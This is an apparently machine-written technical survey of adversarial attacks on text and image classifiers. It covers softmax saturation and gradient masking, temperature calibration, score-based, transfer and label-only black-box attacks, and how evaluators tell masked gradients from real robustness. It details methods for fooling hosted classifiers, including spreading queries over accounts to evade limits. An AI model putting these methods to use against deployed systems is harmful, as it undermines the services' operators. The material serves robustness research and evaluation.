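Changing the temperature did not move the decision boundary, so the whole 39-point rise in accuracy under PWWS is apparent robustness. Established defences produced much smaller gains. Adding DeepWordBug's misspelled texts to the training data raised accuracy under PWWS to 26.11 per cent, and adversarial training with PGD raised it to 26.70 per cent. An evaluator who compared only scores under direct attack would have chosen the temperature change over either defence.

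PWWS still succeeded on a third of the texts that the overconfident network had classified correctly. The attack keeps replacing words even when it chooses them in an arbitrary order, and sometimes a combination of replacements changes the predicted class by chance.

Raina and colleagues ranked the words of each text by importance, once with the ordinary network and once with the overconfident one, to see how much worse the search had become. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They conclude that extreme confidence gives the attacker a very noisy signal.

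Rounding probably causes most of this noise. With two classes, the probability of the true class rises with the logit margin at any temperature. In exact arithmetic, the word that lowers the margin most would therefore also lower the probability most, and both networks would rank the words in the same order. A correlation below 0.3 suggests that many of the drops in probability were rounded to the same value or lost most of their digits. The attacks thus fail for much the same reason as FGSM does on a saturated image classifier, although they never compute a gradient.

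### Calibrating on held-out texts

As with image classifiers, the attacker can undo the effect of overconfidence on the attack by rescaling the logits. They divide the logits of a private copy of the classifier by a temperature $T_a$, run the attack on the copy, and submit the resulting texts to the original classifier.

One way to choose $T_a$ is the calibration method of Guo and colleagues. The attacker takes labelled texts that the classifier did not see in training, and finds the temperature at which their total cross-entropy loss is lowest:

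$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\ln P(y_i \mid x_i;\, T)$$

Calibration uses gradient descent to find a single number, the temperature T, and needs no adversarial examples. It works well on overconfident models because the very large loss on their confident mistakes falls steeply as T rises, so a few of these mistakes are enough to raise T. After calibration, the overconfident network's average confidence was 90.36 per cent, close to its accuracy of 88.96 per cent.

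The ordinary network is also overconfident, by about 8 percentage points, but calibrating it hardly affected the attack, leaving accuracy under PWWS at 20.46 per cent. At a confidence of 97 per cent, the probability can still drop visibly, so this ordinary level of miscalibration didn't protect the model.

Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits a more flexible transformation to the logits. It was far less reliable than temperature scaling, as the overconfident network's accuracy under PWWS fell only to 37.46 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. Unlike a single temperature, Platt scaling can change the predicted class, so a text that fools the rescaled copy may not fool the original.

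### Why underconfident models need a different remedy

Very high temperatures also disrupt the search. Raina and colleagues made an underconfident version of the same network, whose average confidence was 50.00007 per cent. Only about a dozen 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 0.5 and 0.5000007, so many words appear equally important. On film reviews, accuracy rose to 25.17 per cent under PWWS and 32.18 per cent under DeepWordBug, a smaller improvement than overconfidence produced.

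Calibration didn't remove this gain. Accuracy afterwards was 27.58 per cent under PWWS and 31.52 per cent under DeepWordBug. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find for an underconfident model because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident model it can be any number above 1.

A more direct explanation is that the slope of the loss with respect to temperature was too small to move the temperature far. At a confidence of 0.5000007, the logit margin is about 0.000003, and the slope near T = 1 is about a millionth. Raina and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps, which in plain gradient descent would change the temperature by less than 0.0001. Proper calibration would have to lower the temperature to around a millionth. The average confidence after calibration was 50.00004 per cent, so the procedure had almost no effect.

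Their second remedy avoids the loss altogether and looks for the temperature at which the attack works best. If $Q(T)$ is the share of texts still classified correctly after an attack at temperature $T$, the attacker wants

$$T_a = \arg\min_T Q(T)$$

$Q$ has no usable derivative because it counts texts. But accuracy under attack was high at both extremes of confidence and low in between, so a search along one dimension can find the minimum. The attacker first compares T = 1 with T = 10. If the attack works better at T = 10, they search between 1 and a million. Otherwise, they search between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. They search for up to ten rounds using Brent's method, a standard way to narrow down a minimum without derivatives.

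Raina and colleagues ran this search with DeepWordBug on validation texts and used the resulting temperature for all four attacks. On the underconfident network, accuracy fell to 20.86 per cent under PWWS and 21.98 per cent under DeepWordBug, close to the ordinary network's scores. On overconfident networks, the search worked about as well as calibration.

The temperature search takes much longer than calibration, because each temperature tested requires a complete attack on the validation texts, while calibration needs only predictions on ordinary texts. Against an online service, the search also involves sending many nearly identical texts, which the operator may notice and block. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend calibration as the minimum for any evaluation of robustness.

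### Overconfidence by accident

Adversarial training is difficult for text because searching for new word replacements at every training step is too slow. Many methods instead run PGD on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Raina and colleagues adapted one such method from image classification, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which Latorre and colleagues introduced in 2023.

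Latorre and colleagues argued that training on a single worst-case perturbation can make a network less robust to others. Their method, DDi, therefore computes several perturbations of each training example and combines their gradients into one update that should reduce the loss on all of them. It then divides this update by its length (gradient normalisation), so every update has the same length before the optimiser applies the learning rate.

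Calibration reduced the accuracy of DDi-AT, the text version, under the PWWS attack from 61.07 per cent to 23.08 per cent. Before calibration, it classified 87.90 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly, and its average confidence was 99.97 per cent.

Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the normalisation. When they removed that step from DDi-AT, average confidence fell to 96.98 per cent. When they added it to other kinds of training, confidence rose to almost 100 per cent:

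| Training | Gradient normalisation | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy, PWWS (%) | Accuracy, PWWS after calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 97.08 | 20.42 | 20.46 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 99.96 | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| PGD | No | 97.56 | 26.70 | 26.74 |
| PGD | Yes | 99.96 | 64.45 | 25.20 |
| DDi-AT | Yes | 99.97 | 61.07 | 23.08 |

A likely reason is that normalisation cancels the usual slowdown at the end of training. When a network already classifies a batch of texts correctly and confidently, the gradient is small and the batch has little influence on the weights. Normalisation enlarges this gradient to the same length as any other, so the network keeps raising its confidence on texts it has already learned. Gradient clipping, a common alternative that shortens only unusually long gradients, left DDi-AT's confidence at 97.16 per cent.

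Without calibration, DDi-AT seemed to beat plain PGD by more than 34 points. After calibration, it scored lower than plain PGD without normalisation and less than 3 points higher than ordinary training.

The results for ASCC, another adversarial training method, follow the same pattern. However, its calibrated scores with normalisation match its original scores without normalisation to two decimal places under all four attacks. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of figures may have been copied by mistake.

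The results also depended on the strength of the attack used during training. The main DDi-AT network was trained against three steps of PGD. A version trained against seven steps was less accurate than the main network under PWWS before calibration, at 40.06 per cent, but more accurate afterwards, at 31.21 per cent. More thorough training attacks therefore seem to have reduced apparent robustness while increasing real robustness. In one setting with five steps, accuracy before calibration had a standard deviation of 21 points between training runs, so the same training method can produce very different amounts of apparent robustness.

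### Would adversarial examples from another network have exposed it?

An attacker could skip the temperature and look for adversarial examples on an ordinary network instead. Raina and colleagues tried this by attacking the ordinary DeBERTa and giving the altered reviews to the DDi-AT network. Its accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack on the DDi-AT network | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
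|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.18 | 56.54 | 61.07 | 66.73 |
| Transferred from the ordinary network | 48.91 | 52.47 | 50.00 | 48.53 |
| Direct, after calibration | 31.80 | 18.36 | 23.08 | 22.89 |

Transfer lowered accuracy under three of the attacks, which shows that the direct attacks had missed adversarial examples. But it missed most of the weakness that calibration exposed, and with BAE it was less effective than the direct attack. This may be partly because these attacks stop as soon as the first network changes its answer. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by continuing until the first network was confidently wrong, and all their examples then fooled the distilled network.

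### Other networks and other texts

A very low temperature had a similar effect on two other networks. On film reviews, accuracy under PWWS rose from 21.23 to 58.66 per cent for RoBERTa and from 21.20 to 53.25 per cent for BERT. DDi-AT reached 54.85 per cent for RoBERTa and 51.50 per cent for BERT.

The data set made more difference. On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, the overconfident DeBERTa scored 88.21 per cent under PWWS, compared with 42.25 per cent at the ordinary temperature. It scored 93.75 per cent on unaltered articles, so the attack lowered its accuracy by only about 5.5 percentage points. The underconfident version reached 70.79 per cent under attack, a far larger gain than on film reviews. On Twitter messages labelled with one of six emotions, overconfidence raised accuracy under PWWS only from 11.80 to 28.85 per cent.

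Raina and colleagues report these scores without calibration. For the networks with a changed temperature, the whole gain must be illusory anyway, but the uncalibrated figure for DDi-AT, 88.96 per cent accuracy on AG News, doesn't show whether that result is as misleading as its score on film reviews.

All three networks are encoders, which read a whole text at once and are much smaller than the large language models behind chatbots. Raina and colleagues left out large models mainly because fine-tuned encoders were usually better at these tasks. Mistral-7B, given five worked examples, matched DeBERTa on film reviews but scored 78.57 per cent to DeBERTa's 83.70 per cent when judging whether sentences were grammatical. The researchers say that how extreme confidence affects large models is an open question.

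All four attacks rely on the model's output probabilities, so the experiments don't cover text attacks that use gradients. An attacker who has the logits could rank words by the drop in the logit margin, which doesn't saturate. With two classes, this would give the ordinary network's ranking without calibration.

### Later work

Raina and colleagues also recommend training at a high temperature as a real defence, provided that the evaluator calibrates the model before attacking it. Wang and Lin (2025) used this method in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a comparison of defences on six data sets. At a training temperature of 10, DeBERTa's accuracy on film reviews under attack by TextFooler rose from 9.94 to 47.84 per cent. None of the six other published defences exceeded 17.92 per cent.

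Wang and Lin ran the attacks with their default settings and do not mention calibrating the models first. On the same reviews, Raina and colleagues had measured scores of 23.23 per cent for a DeBERTa model trained at temperature 10 and then calibrated, and 18.79 per cent for one trained at temperature 1. When they omitted calibration for a model trained at temperature 200, its score rose from 26.83 to 56.62 per cent. Most of the 38-point gain in Wang and Lin's comparison is therefore probably illusory.

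Wang and Lin credit the method with correcting overconfidence. But a network trained at temperature 10 and used at temperature 1 is likely to be more confident, as defensive distillation had already shown. TextFooler also needed about 180 queries per text instead of 101. This increase is consistent with the attack no longer being able to rank the words, although a truly robust network would also take longer to fool.

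They also propose a variant that adjusts the temperature to the network's uncertainty about each training text:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it can't exceed 0.69. Wang and Lin set $T_{\text{base}}$ to 10 and α to 0.5, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35, and the variant is almost the same as training at a fixed temperature. Its score of 49.44 per cent raises the same doubt.

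No published study seems to have repeated the temperature experiment on a large language model used as a classifier. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) tests a related idea with an attack that asks a language model how confident it is and uses the answers to choose word substitutions. If a model always claimed complete certainty, its answers couldn't guide this attack, much as a saturated softmax gives a gradient-based attack little usable gradient. GPT-4o was more robust to the substitutions, but it was also better at stating its confidence, so extreme overconfidence isn't an obvious explanation. *JevAdvBench* (2026) likewise found that synonym swaps and similar edits had little effect on a model trained to make calibrated decisions. A failed text attack therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is saturated.

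*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) compares guard models' decisions on different paraphrases of the same text. Guard models are language models that decide whether a text is harmful. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, changing the temperature can neither create nor remove a disagreement between the decisions on two paraphrases. If the evaluator writes the paraphrases in advance, without using the model's probabilities to search for them, saturation can't disrupt the test either.

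## Does the defence protect a model whose weights are hidden?

An attacker often sees only a classifier's outputs, for example when the classifier runs on a company's servers. The attacker then can't divide the logits by a constant, which is the simplest way to undo saturation. High-confidence training can block attacks that measure small changes in the returned probabilities, but it does little against attackers who build adversarial examples on a model of their own or who use only the predicted class.

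### Estimating the gradient from returned probabilities

A score-based attack uses the probabilities that the classifier returns. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack in this way. The attacker raises one brightness value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two replies:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

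Here $f$ is a loss computed from the returned probabilities, $e_i$ is 1 at brightness value $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each entry of the gradient takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 536,406 for a picture sized for Inception-v3, a large image classifier. ZOO therefore estimates only 128 entries at a time. It fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every picture tested, with changes of average length 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box attack. A run of 1,000 rounds takes 256,000 queries, and the attacker may repeat it up to nine times to find the best balance between the size of the change and the loss.

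Saturation can leave this attacker with nothing to measure. Suppose that a small change to a picture lowers the logit margin of a two-class classifier from 3 to 2.5. If training has made all the logits 20 times larger, the same change lowers the margin from 60 to 50. The replies before and after the change are:

| What the service returns | Ordinary classifier | Saturated classifier |
|---|---|---|
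| True class, four decimals | 0.9526, then 0.9241 | 1.0000, then 1.0000 |
| Wrong class, four decimals | 0.0474, then 0.0759 | 0.0000, then 0.0000 |
| Wrong class, 32-bit number | 0.0474, then 0.0759 | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷, then 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| Logarithm of the wrong class's probability | −3.05, then −2.58 | −60, then −50 |

The true class's probability rounds to 1.0000 at any margin above 9.9, or to 1.00 above 5.3 if only two decimals are shown. With four decimals, the saturated classifier's margin must fall from 60 to 9.9 before the displayed probability changes. If it falls evenly, the attacker must cover five-sixths of the distance to the decision boundary without any guidance.

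Rounding also hinders attacks on ordinary classifiers. If the margin of 3 changes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of brightness, the model's replies to ZOO's two queries differ by less than 0.000005, which is too small to show at four decimals. The attacker then has to use larger steps or change many values at once. No published study seems to have measured how rounding affects attacks on saturated classifiers.

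### What logarithms give back

Chen, Zhang and colleagues computed their loss from the logarithms of the probabilities. For an untargeted attack it is

$$f(x) = \max\Big( \ln p_{\text{true}} - \max_{k \neq \text{true}} \ln p_k,\; -\kappa \Big)$$

They called the logarithm "essential" because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. *AutoZOOM* (2018), which needs fewer queries, also allows for this step, to reduce large variations in the scores. It works because the sum in the softmax cancels when the attacker subtracts two logarithms:

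$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$$

The loss is the logit margin, which doesn't saturate. An attacker who receives every class's probability as an unrounded 32-bit number can recover the differences between the logits and rescale them. This works until the wrong class's probability underflows, at a margin of about 103. Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't test a saturated classifier, but the formula applies to any softmax output.

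A service that returns log-probabilities removes this limit if it computes them directly from the logits. The attacker needs the log-probability of at least one wrong class, because the top class's is almost zero when the margin is large. Taking logarithms of rounded probabilities doesn't help the attacker, since the logarithm of 0.0000 is minus infinity before and after the input changes.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoided estimating gradients. Their attacker changes randomly placed squares of the picture and keeps the changes that improve the loss. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, it needed between a third and a little over half as many queries as the best earlier attack. They write that gradient masking doesn't affect it. The same random search broke Tsilivis and colleagues' networks, but there the attacker could use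 the logits. If a service returns 1.0000 after every change, the attacker can't tell which squares to keep. But the changes are close to the full budget from the start, so the search may leave the flat region by chance.

Defenders can also change the returned scores without retraining the classifier. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) adds noise to the probabilities while limiting how often the noise changes the predicted class. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the logits by a random factor, and acknowledges that this makes the scores less useful for applications that need accurate confidence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) alters the scores so that an attacker's estimated gradient points in a misleading direction. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that attackers need more queries, but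 not that their attacks fail.

### Building adversarial examples on a substitute

A transfer attack uses another network's gradient instead of the saturated classifier's. In the substitute attack from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker needs only about 100 pictures to start training this other network, the substitute. They make a new picture from each existing one by changing every brightness value by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the substitute's gradient for the class the target returned. They get the new pictures' labels from the target classifier, retrain the substitute, and repeat. The number of pictures doubles each round, from 100 to 6,400 after six rounds. The new pictures lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help it copy the target's decision boundary. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute.

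The researchers tried this on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, which misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples when each pixel was changed by at most 0.3 of the brightness range. The substitute didn't have to be very accurate. One whose training began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad classified only 67.00 per cent of test digits correctly, but 78.72 per cent of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's classifier. Against Amazon's classifier, extending only a random subset of the pictures in later rounds cut the queries from 6,400 to 2,000 and lowered the success rate only from 96.78 to 95.68 per cent.

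These services didn't offer defensive distillation, so the researchers, four of whom had helped design it, tested it on their own MNIST classifiers, distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute at every temperature, though they report the success rates only as curves on a graph. They attribute this success to the substitute, which isn't distilled and so keeps a usable gradient. Even if the substitute did saturate, the attacker could rescale its logits, having access to its weights.

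The same attack was much less effective against one adversarially trained network. The researchers trained two MNIST networks on FGSM pictures, one with a budget of 0.15 and the other with 0.3, and attacked both with a budget of 0.3. Direct FGSM fooled the first network on 10.12 per cent of the pictures, but pictures made using the substitute fooled it on 38.54 per cent, a sign that its gradient was misleading. The rates for the second network were 0.91 and 1.31 per cent. Because FGSM is a weak attack, the second network's low rates don't prove that it is robust, but they show that a substitute doesn't automatically defeat a defence.

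Transfer attacks can also fail on networks with no defence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a substitute for an undefended MNIST classifier. FGSM pictures made with the substitute fooled the classifier only 40.6 per cent of the time, and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class 7.48 per cent of the time. Raina and colleagues' transferred texts also failed to expose most of their classifier's weakness. However, Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence pictures all fooled a distilled network.

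An older version of the same model can be a particularly good substitute. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warns that if a company has ever released the original model, or one distilled at a low temperature, attackers can use it to bypass a later version distilled at any temperature. The researchers concede that this isn't strictly a black-box attack.

Attackers can also combine several ready-made networks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 of them against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. The attack changed the top label for 91 of 100 pictures, averaging 2.9 queries per picture, with a perturbation budget of 12 levels out of 255. The test was lenient because any new top label counted as a success, even one that meant much the same as the old. But with so few queries, the attack can't have depended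 much on small changes in the service's scores.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

Google Cloud Vision returns a list of labels that varies in length and may not include the target class. The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) therefore started from a picture of the target class. In one example, it began with a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service still labelled as a dog.

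Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also started from a picture on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but used only the predicted class. Their Boundary Attack works as follows:

1. Start from random noise that the classifier assigns to a wrong class. For a targeted attack, start from a picture of the target class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same.
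3. If the classifier still returns a wrong class, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new picture if its class is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one. Repeat from step 2.

The attacker adjusts the size of the random steps so that about half of them stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which suggests the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not affect this attack.

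Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's code to distil an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network. FGSM failed on both, but the Boundary Attack found small adversarial changes. They measured each change by its mean square across all brightness values. The median change rose from 0.0036 on the ordinary MNIST network to 0.0042 on the distilled one, and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10.

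"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks" calls the sizes of the adversarial changes with and without distillation "fairly similar" and concludes that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. This is fair for MNIST, where distillation increased the length of the change by about 8 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the increase was about 50 per cent, though the typical change was still less than one brightness level out of 255. Carlini and Wagner's attack had also found adversarial examples further away on their distilled CIFAR-10 network. Since the Boundary Attack uses no gradient, its result makes it more likely that distillation had moved the CIFAR-10 boundary a little.

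The Boundary Attack needs very many queries. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, it used about 1.2 million predictions per picture before it stopped improving, although its changes were almost invisible much earlier. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, but most of the changes were larger than on the ImageNet networks and some were slightly noticeable.

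### A more efficient search

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by using replies that the Boundary Attack throws away. Their attacker first finds a picture almost exactly on the boundary, by repeatedly halving the distance between a misclassified picture and the original. They then submit many slightly altered versions of it and estimate the direction that leads into the wrong class:

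$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

Each $u_b$ is a random direction, δ is a small step and $B$ is the number of versions, which starts at 100 and grows each round. The function φ is 1 if the classifier returns a wrong class and −1 if it returns the true one. The formula therefore adds the directions that lead to a wrong class and subtracts those that lead back to the true class. The result approximates the direction of the margin's gradient, although each reply contains only a label. The attacker takes a step in this direction, returns to the boundary by moving towards the original, and repeats.

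Distillation protected an MNIST network only against attacks that needed its gradient. With a budget of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack, which does not use the weights, succeeded on 86 per cent of the pictures with 1,000 queries and on 99 per cent with 50,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that gradient masking had no large influence on the number of queries needed. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, the same attack succeeded on only 11.0 per cent with 50,000 queries at the same budget. This was slightly higher than the 7.4 per cent reached by BIM, which has full access to the weights.

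The researchers also compared the two label-only attacks on undefended ResNets. The table gives the median of the largest change to any brightness value, in levels out of 255:

| Data set | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 32 | 27 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 67 | 60 | 7.7 |
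| ImageNet | HopSkipJumpAttack | 15 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

The comparison somewhat favours HopSkipJumpAttack, because the Boundary Attack is designed to reduce the Euclidean length of the change rather than its largest entry. But HopSkipJumpAttack also produced much smaller Euclidean changes than the Boundary Attack at 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Targeted attacks take more queries, and on ImageNet they still needed tens of thousands to produce changes that people wouldn't notice.

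Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries these attacks need. Many recent attacks use ray search, in which the attacker chooses a direction, measures how far the picture must move before its label changes, and looks for the direction with the shortest distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines label-only and transfer attacks by using substitute networks to suggest promising directions. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search itself. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) considers attacks limited to fewer than 100 queries, where a poor starting direction is hard to correct. *GuidedRay* (2026) looks for better directions for targeted attacks. The query counts for these attacks on ordinary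 classifiers should also apply to saturated ones, as long as saturation hasn't moved the boundary.

### What the defender gains

High-confidence training can make some ready-made attack tools fail on a hosted classifier. For instance, an attacker who runs ZOO on rounded probabilities may see no change in the outputs and give up. An attacker who notices the problem can switch to a method that needs only the predicted class, which usually takes more queries. The defender could force the same switch without any training by returning only the predicted class, as in Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment. If a service already does this, high-confidence training hides nothing more from the attacker.

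The extra queries may matter little in practice. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about half a minute and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours. A service can set a lower limit or block users who submit many nearly identical pictures. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also say that adding an "unknown" class for uncertain pictures near the boundary may make label-only attacks less effective. However, attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, and those with a good substitute model may need to submit only the finished picture.

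## How can an evaluator tell missing gradients from real robustness?

When an attack fails, an evaluator who has the classifier's weights can usually tell whether it missed adversarial examples within the budget. They can do this by comparing attacks whose results should agree and by inspecting the gradient.

### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four results that shouldn't occur if a white-box attack is searching well:

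1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
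4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports that every gradient-masking defence known to its authors showed at least one of these signs, though it says the list may not cover every case. The paper uses the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, which it found in seven of the nine defences it examined. Three of the seven shattered the gradient, meaning that a non-differentiable step or numerical instability made it missing or wrong. Two added randomness, and two passed the picture through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

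Softmax saturation counts as numerical instability in this scheme, but none of the seven used high-confidence training. Gupta and Ajanthan provide a better test of the signs because they looked for them in binary networks (networks whose weights can take only two values), many of which have saturated outputs.

A one-step attack beating an iterative one is a sign of faulty gradients, but it rarely appears on a saturated network. If the gradient is zero on every picture, FGSM and PGD both leave the pictures unchanged and the network scores the same under each, as Yang and colleagues' super-fitted networks did. If the gradient is zero on only some pictures, PGD still does better on the rest. PGD beat FGSM on all 14 binary networks that Gupta and Ajanthan tested, even though repairing the gradient lowered accuracy under PGD on all of them. The sign is more useful when gradients exist but an attack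 that follows them in small steps gets stuck.

Comparing black-box and white-box attacks works better, because many black-box attacks don't depend on the cross-entropy gradient. A ResNet-18 with binary weights kept 26.98 per cent accuracy under PGD but only 0.41 per cent under Square Attack, the random search described earlier. A black-box attack that lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack can also expose other causes of false robustness. Thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, kept 80 per cent accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but only 67 per cent on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

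However, a white-box attack can outperform a black-box attack and still be much weaker than it could be. On a second ResNet-18, which had quantised activations (the outputs of its neurons) as well as binary weights, PGD was stronger than Square Attack, as expected, reducing accuracy to 8.57 per cent compared with 21.45 per cent. PGD with a repaired gradient reduced it to 0.03 per cent.

Removing the limit on how much the attack can change the picture also exposes complete saturation, as it did for the ballot classifier trained only on clear bubbles. But when Gupta and Ajanthan raised this limit for PGD on a binary ResNet-18, they saw no sign of masking. They attribute this to PGD's random starting point, which can be far from the original picture when the limit is high, and the gradient there may no longer be zero. The test is therefore more informative if the evaluator also runs the attack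 from the unaltered picture.

Random sampling is the least useful of the four for saturated networks, because random changes to the input mostly cancel out and seldom reach the decision boundary. Failing to find an adversarial example this way is therefore weak evidence of robustness, though finding one proves that the network is vulnerable.

Gupta and Ajanthan also ran PGD with more steps and more random starts. Extra steps didn't strengthen the attack on the binary ResNet-18, but using 20 random starts instead of one reduced its accuracy from 26.98 to 17.91 per cent. If the measured accuracy is still falling as restarts are added, it can't be close to the accuracy under the best possible attack.

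### Counting the zeros

The most direct evidence of saturation is the share of pictures whose computed gradient is exactly zero in every entry. This share should be measured only over correctly classified pictures, because misclassified ones usually keep a large gradient. The gradients should be computed at the same numerical precision as in the attack.

Nayebi and Ganguli proposed a defence that shows why this count matters, in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). They wanted to stop networks from behaving linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They therefore pushed the neurons inside the network, not only its output, into saturation. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, gives the penalty that they added to the training loss:

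$$\lambda \sum_i \phi_c(h_i), \qquad \phi_c(h) = \inf_{h' :\, \phi'(h') = 0} |h - h'|$$

Here $h_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, φ is the function that the neuron applies to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the distance from each input to the nearest point where φ is flat. A sigmoid neuron flattens out near outputs of 0 and 1, and a ReLU neuron is flat for all negative inputs, which it replaces with zero. According to the survey, the method improved robustness to both simple and iterative attacks, but a zero gradient stops both kinds.

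Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained three-layer networks with this penalty and attacked them with FGSM. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Neurons | Training | Unaltered | FGSM | FGSM, repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Ordinary | 98 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Sigmoid | Saturated | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
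| ReLU | Ordinary | 98.7 | 0.2 | not tested |
| ReLU | Saturated | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

In the saturated sigmoid network, the whole gradient was exactly zero for 97.9 per cent of the pictures, so FGSM left them unchanged. The few nonzero entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than those in the ordinary network.

To repair the gradient, Brendel and Bethge copied the sigmoid network and reduced the copy's gain, the factor that multiplies each sigmoid's input. They computed the gradient on this copy and tested the resulting images on the original network. FGSM worked well when the gain was below a thousandth of its original value. At higher gains, the attack's success rate fell as zeros appeared in the gradient.

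The ReLU network needed a different fix because its softmax had saturated. Brendel and Bethge scaled down the last layer's activations, which is much the same as raising the softmax temperature. A penalty aimed at the hidden neurons had therefore unintentionally trained the network to make high-confidence predictions.

Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't be certain the original networks would fail in the same way. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original networks' robustness to be more than a numerical effect. In their own networks, the apparent robustness was clearly a numerical effect, since a single FGSM step removed almost all of it.

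A gradient can also mislead an attack without containing zeros, so counting zeros can miss the problem. Gupta and Ajanthan measured the Euclidean length of the gradient's signs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture if no entry is zero. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average over 500 correctly classified pictures was 43.9. If each picture's gradient was either entirely zero or free of zeros, about a fifth of the gradients were entirely zero. For the ResNet-18 with quantised activations, the average was at its maximum, so practically no entries were zero. Yet this network's accuracy under PGD fell from 8.57 to 0.03 per cent after the repair. Rounding may have changed some of the signs, as it does when the true class drops out of the gradient.

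### Varying the temperature

A second measurement avoids this weakness. The evaluator attacks copies of the classifier at several temperatures, tests the resulting images on the original, and records robust accuracy at each temperature. Croce and Hein took this approach with the neural-level-sets network, dividing its logits by up to 1,000. Calibration served the same purpose in Raina and colleagues' work on text.

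Gupta and Ajanthan chose a suitable temperature for each quantised network and ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Network | Quantised parts | Unaltered | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD, adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
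| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

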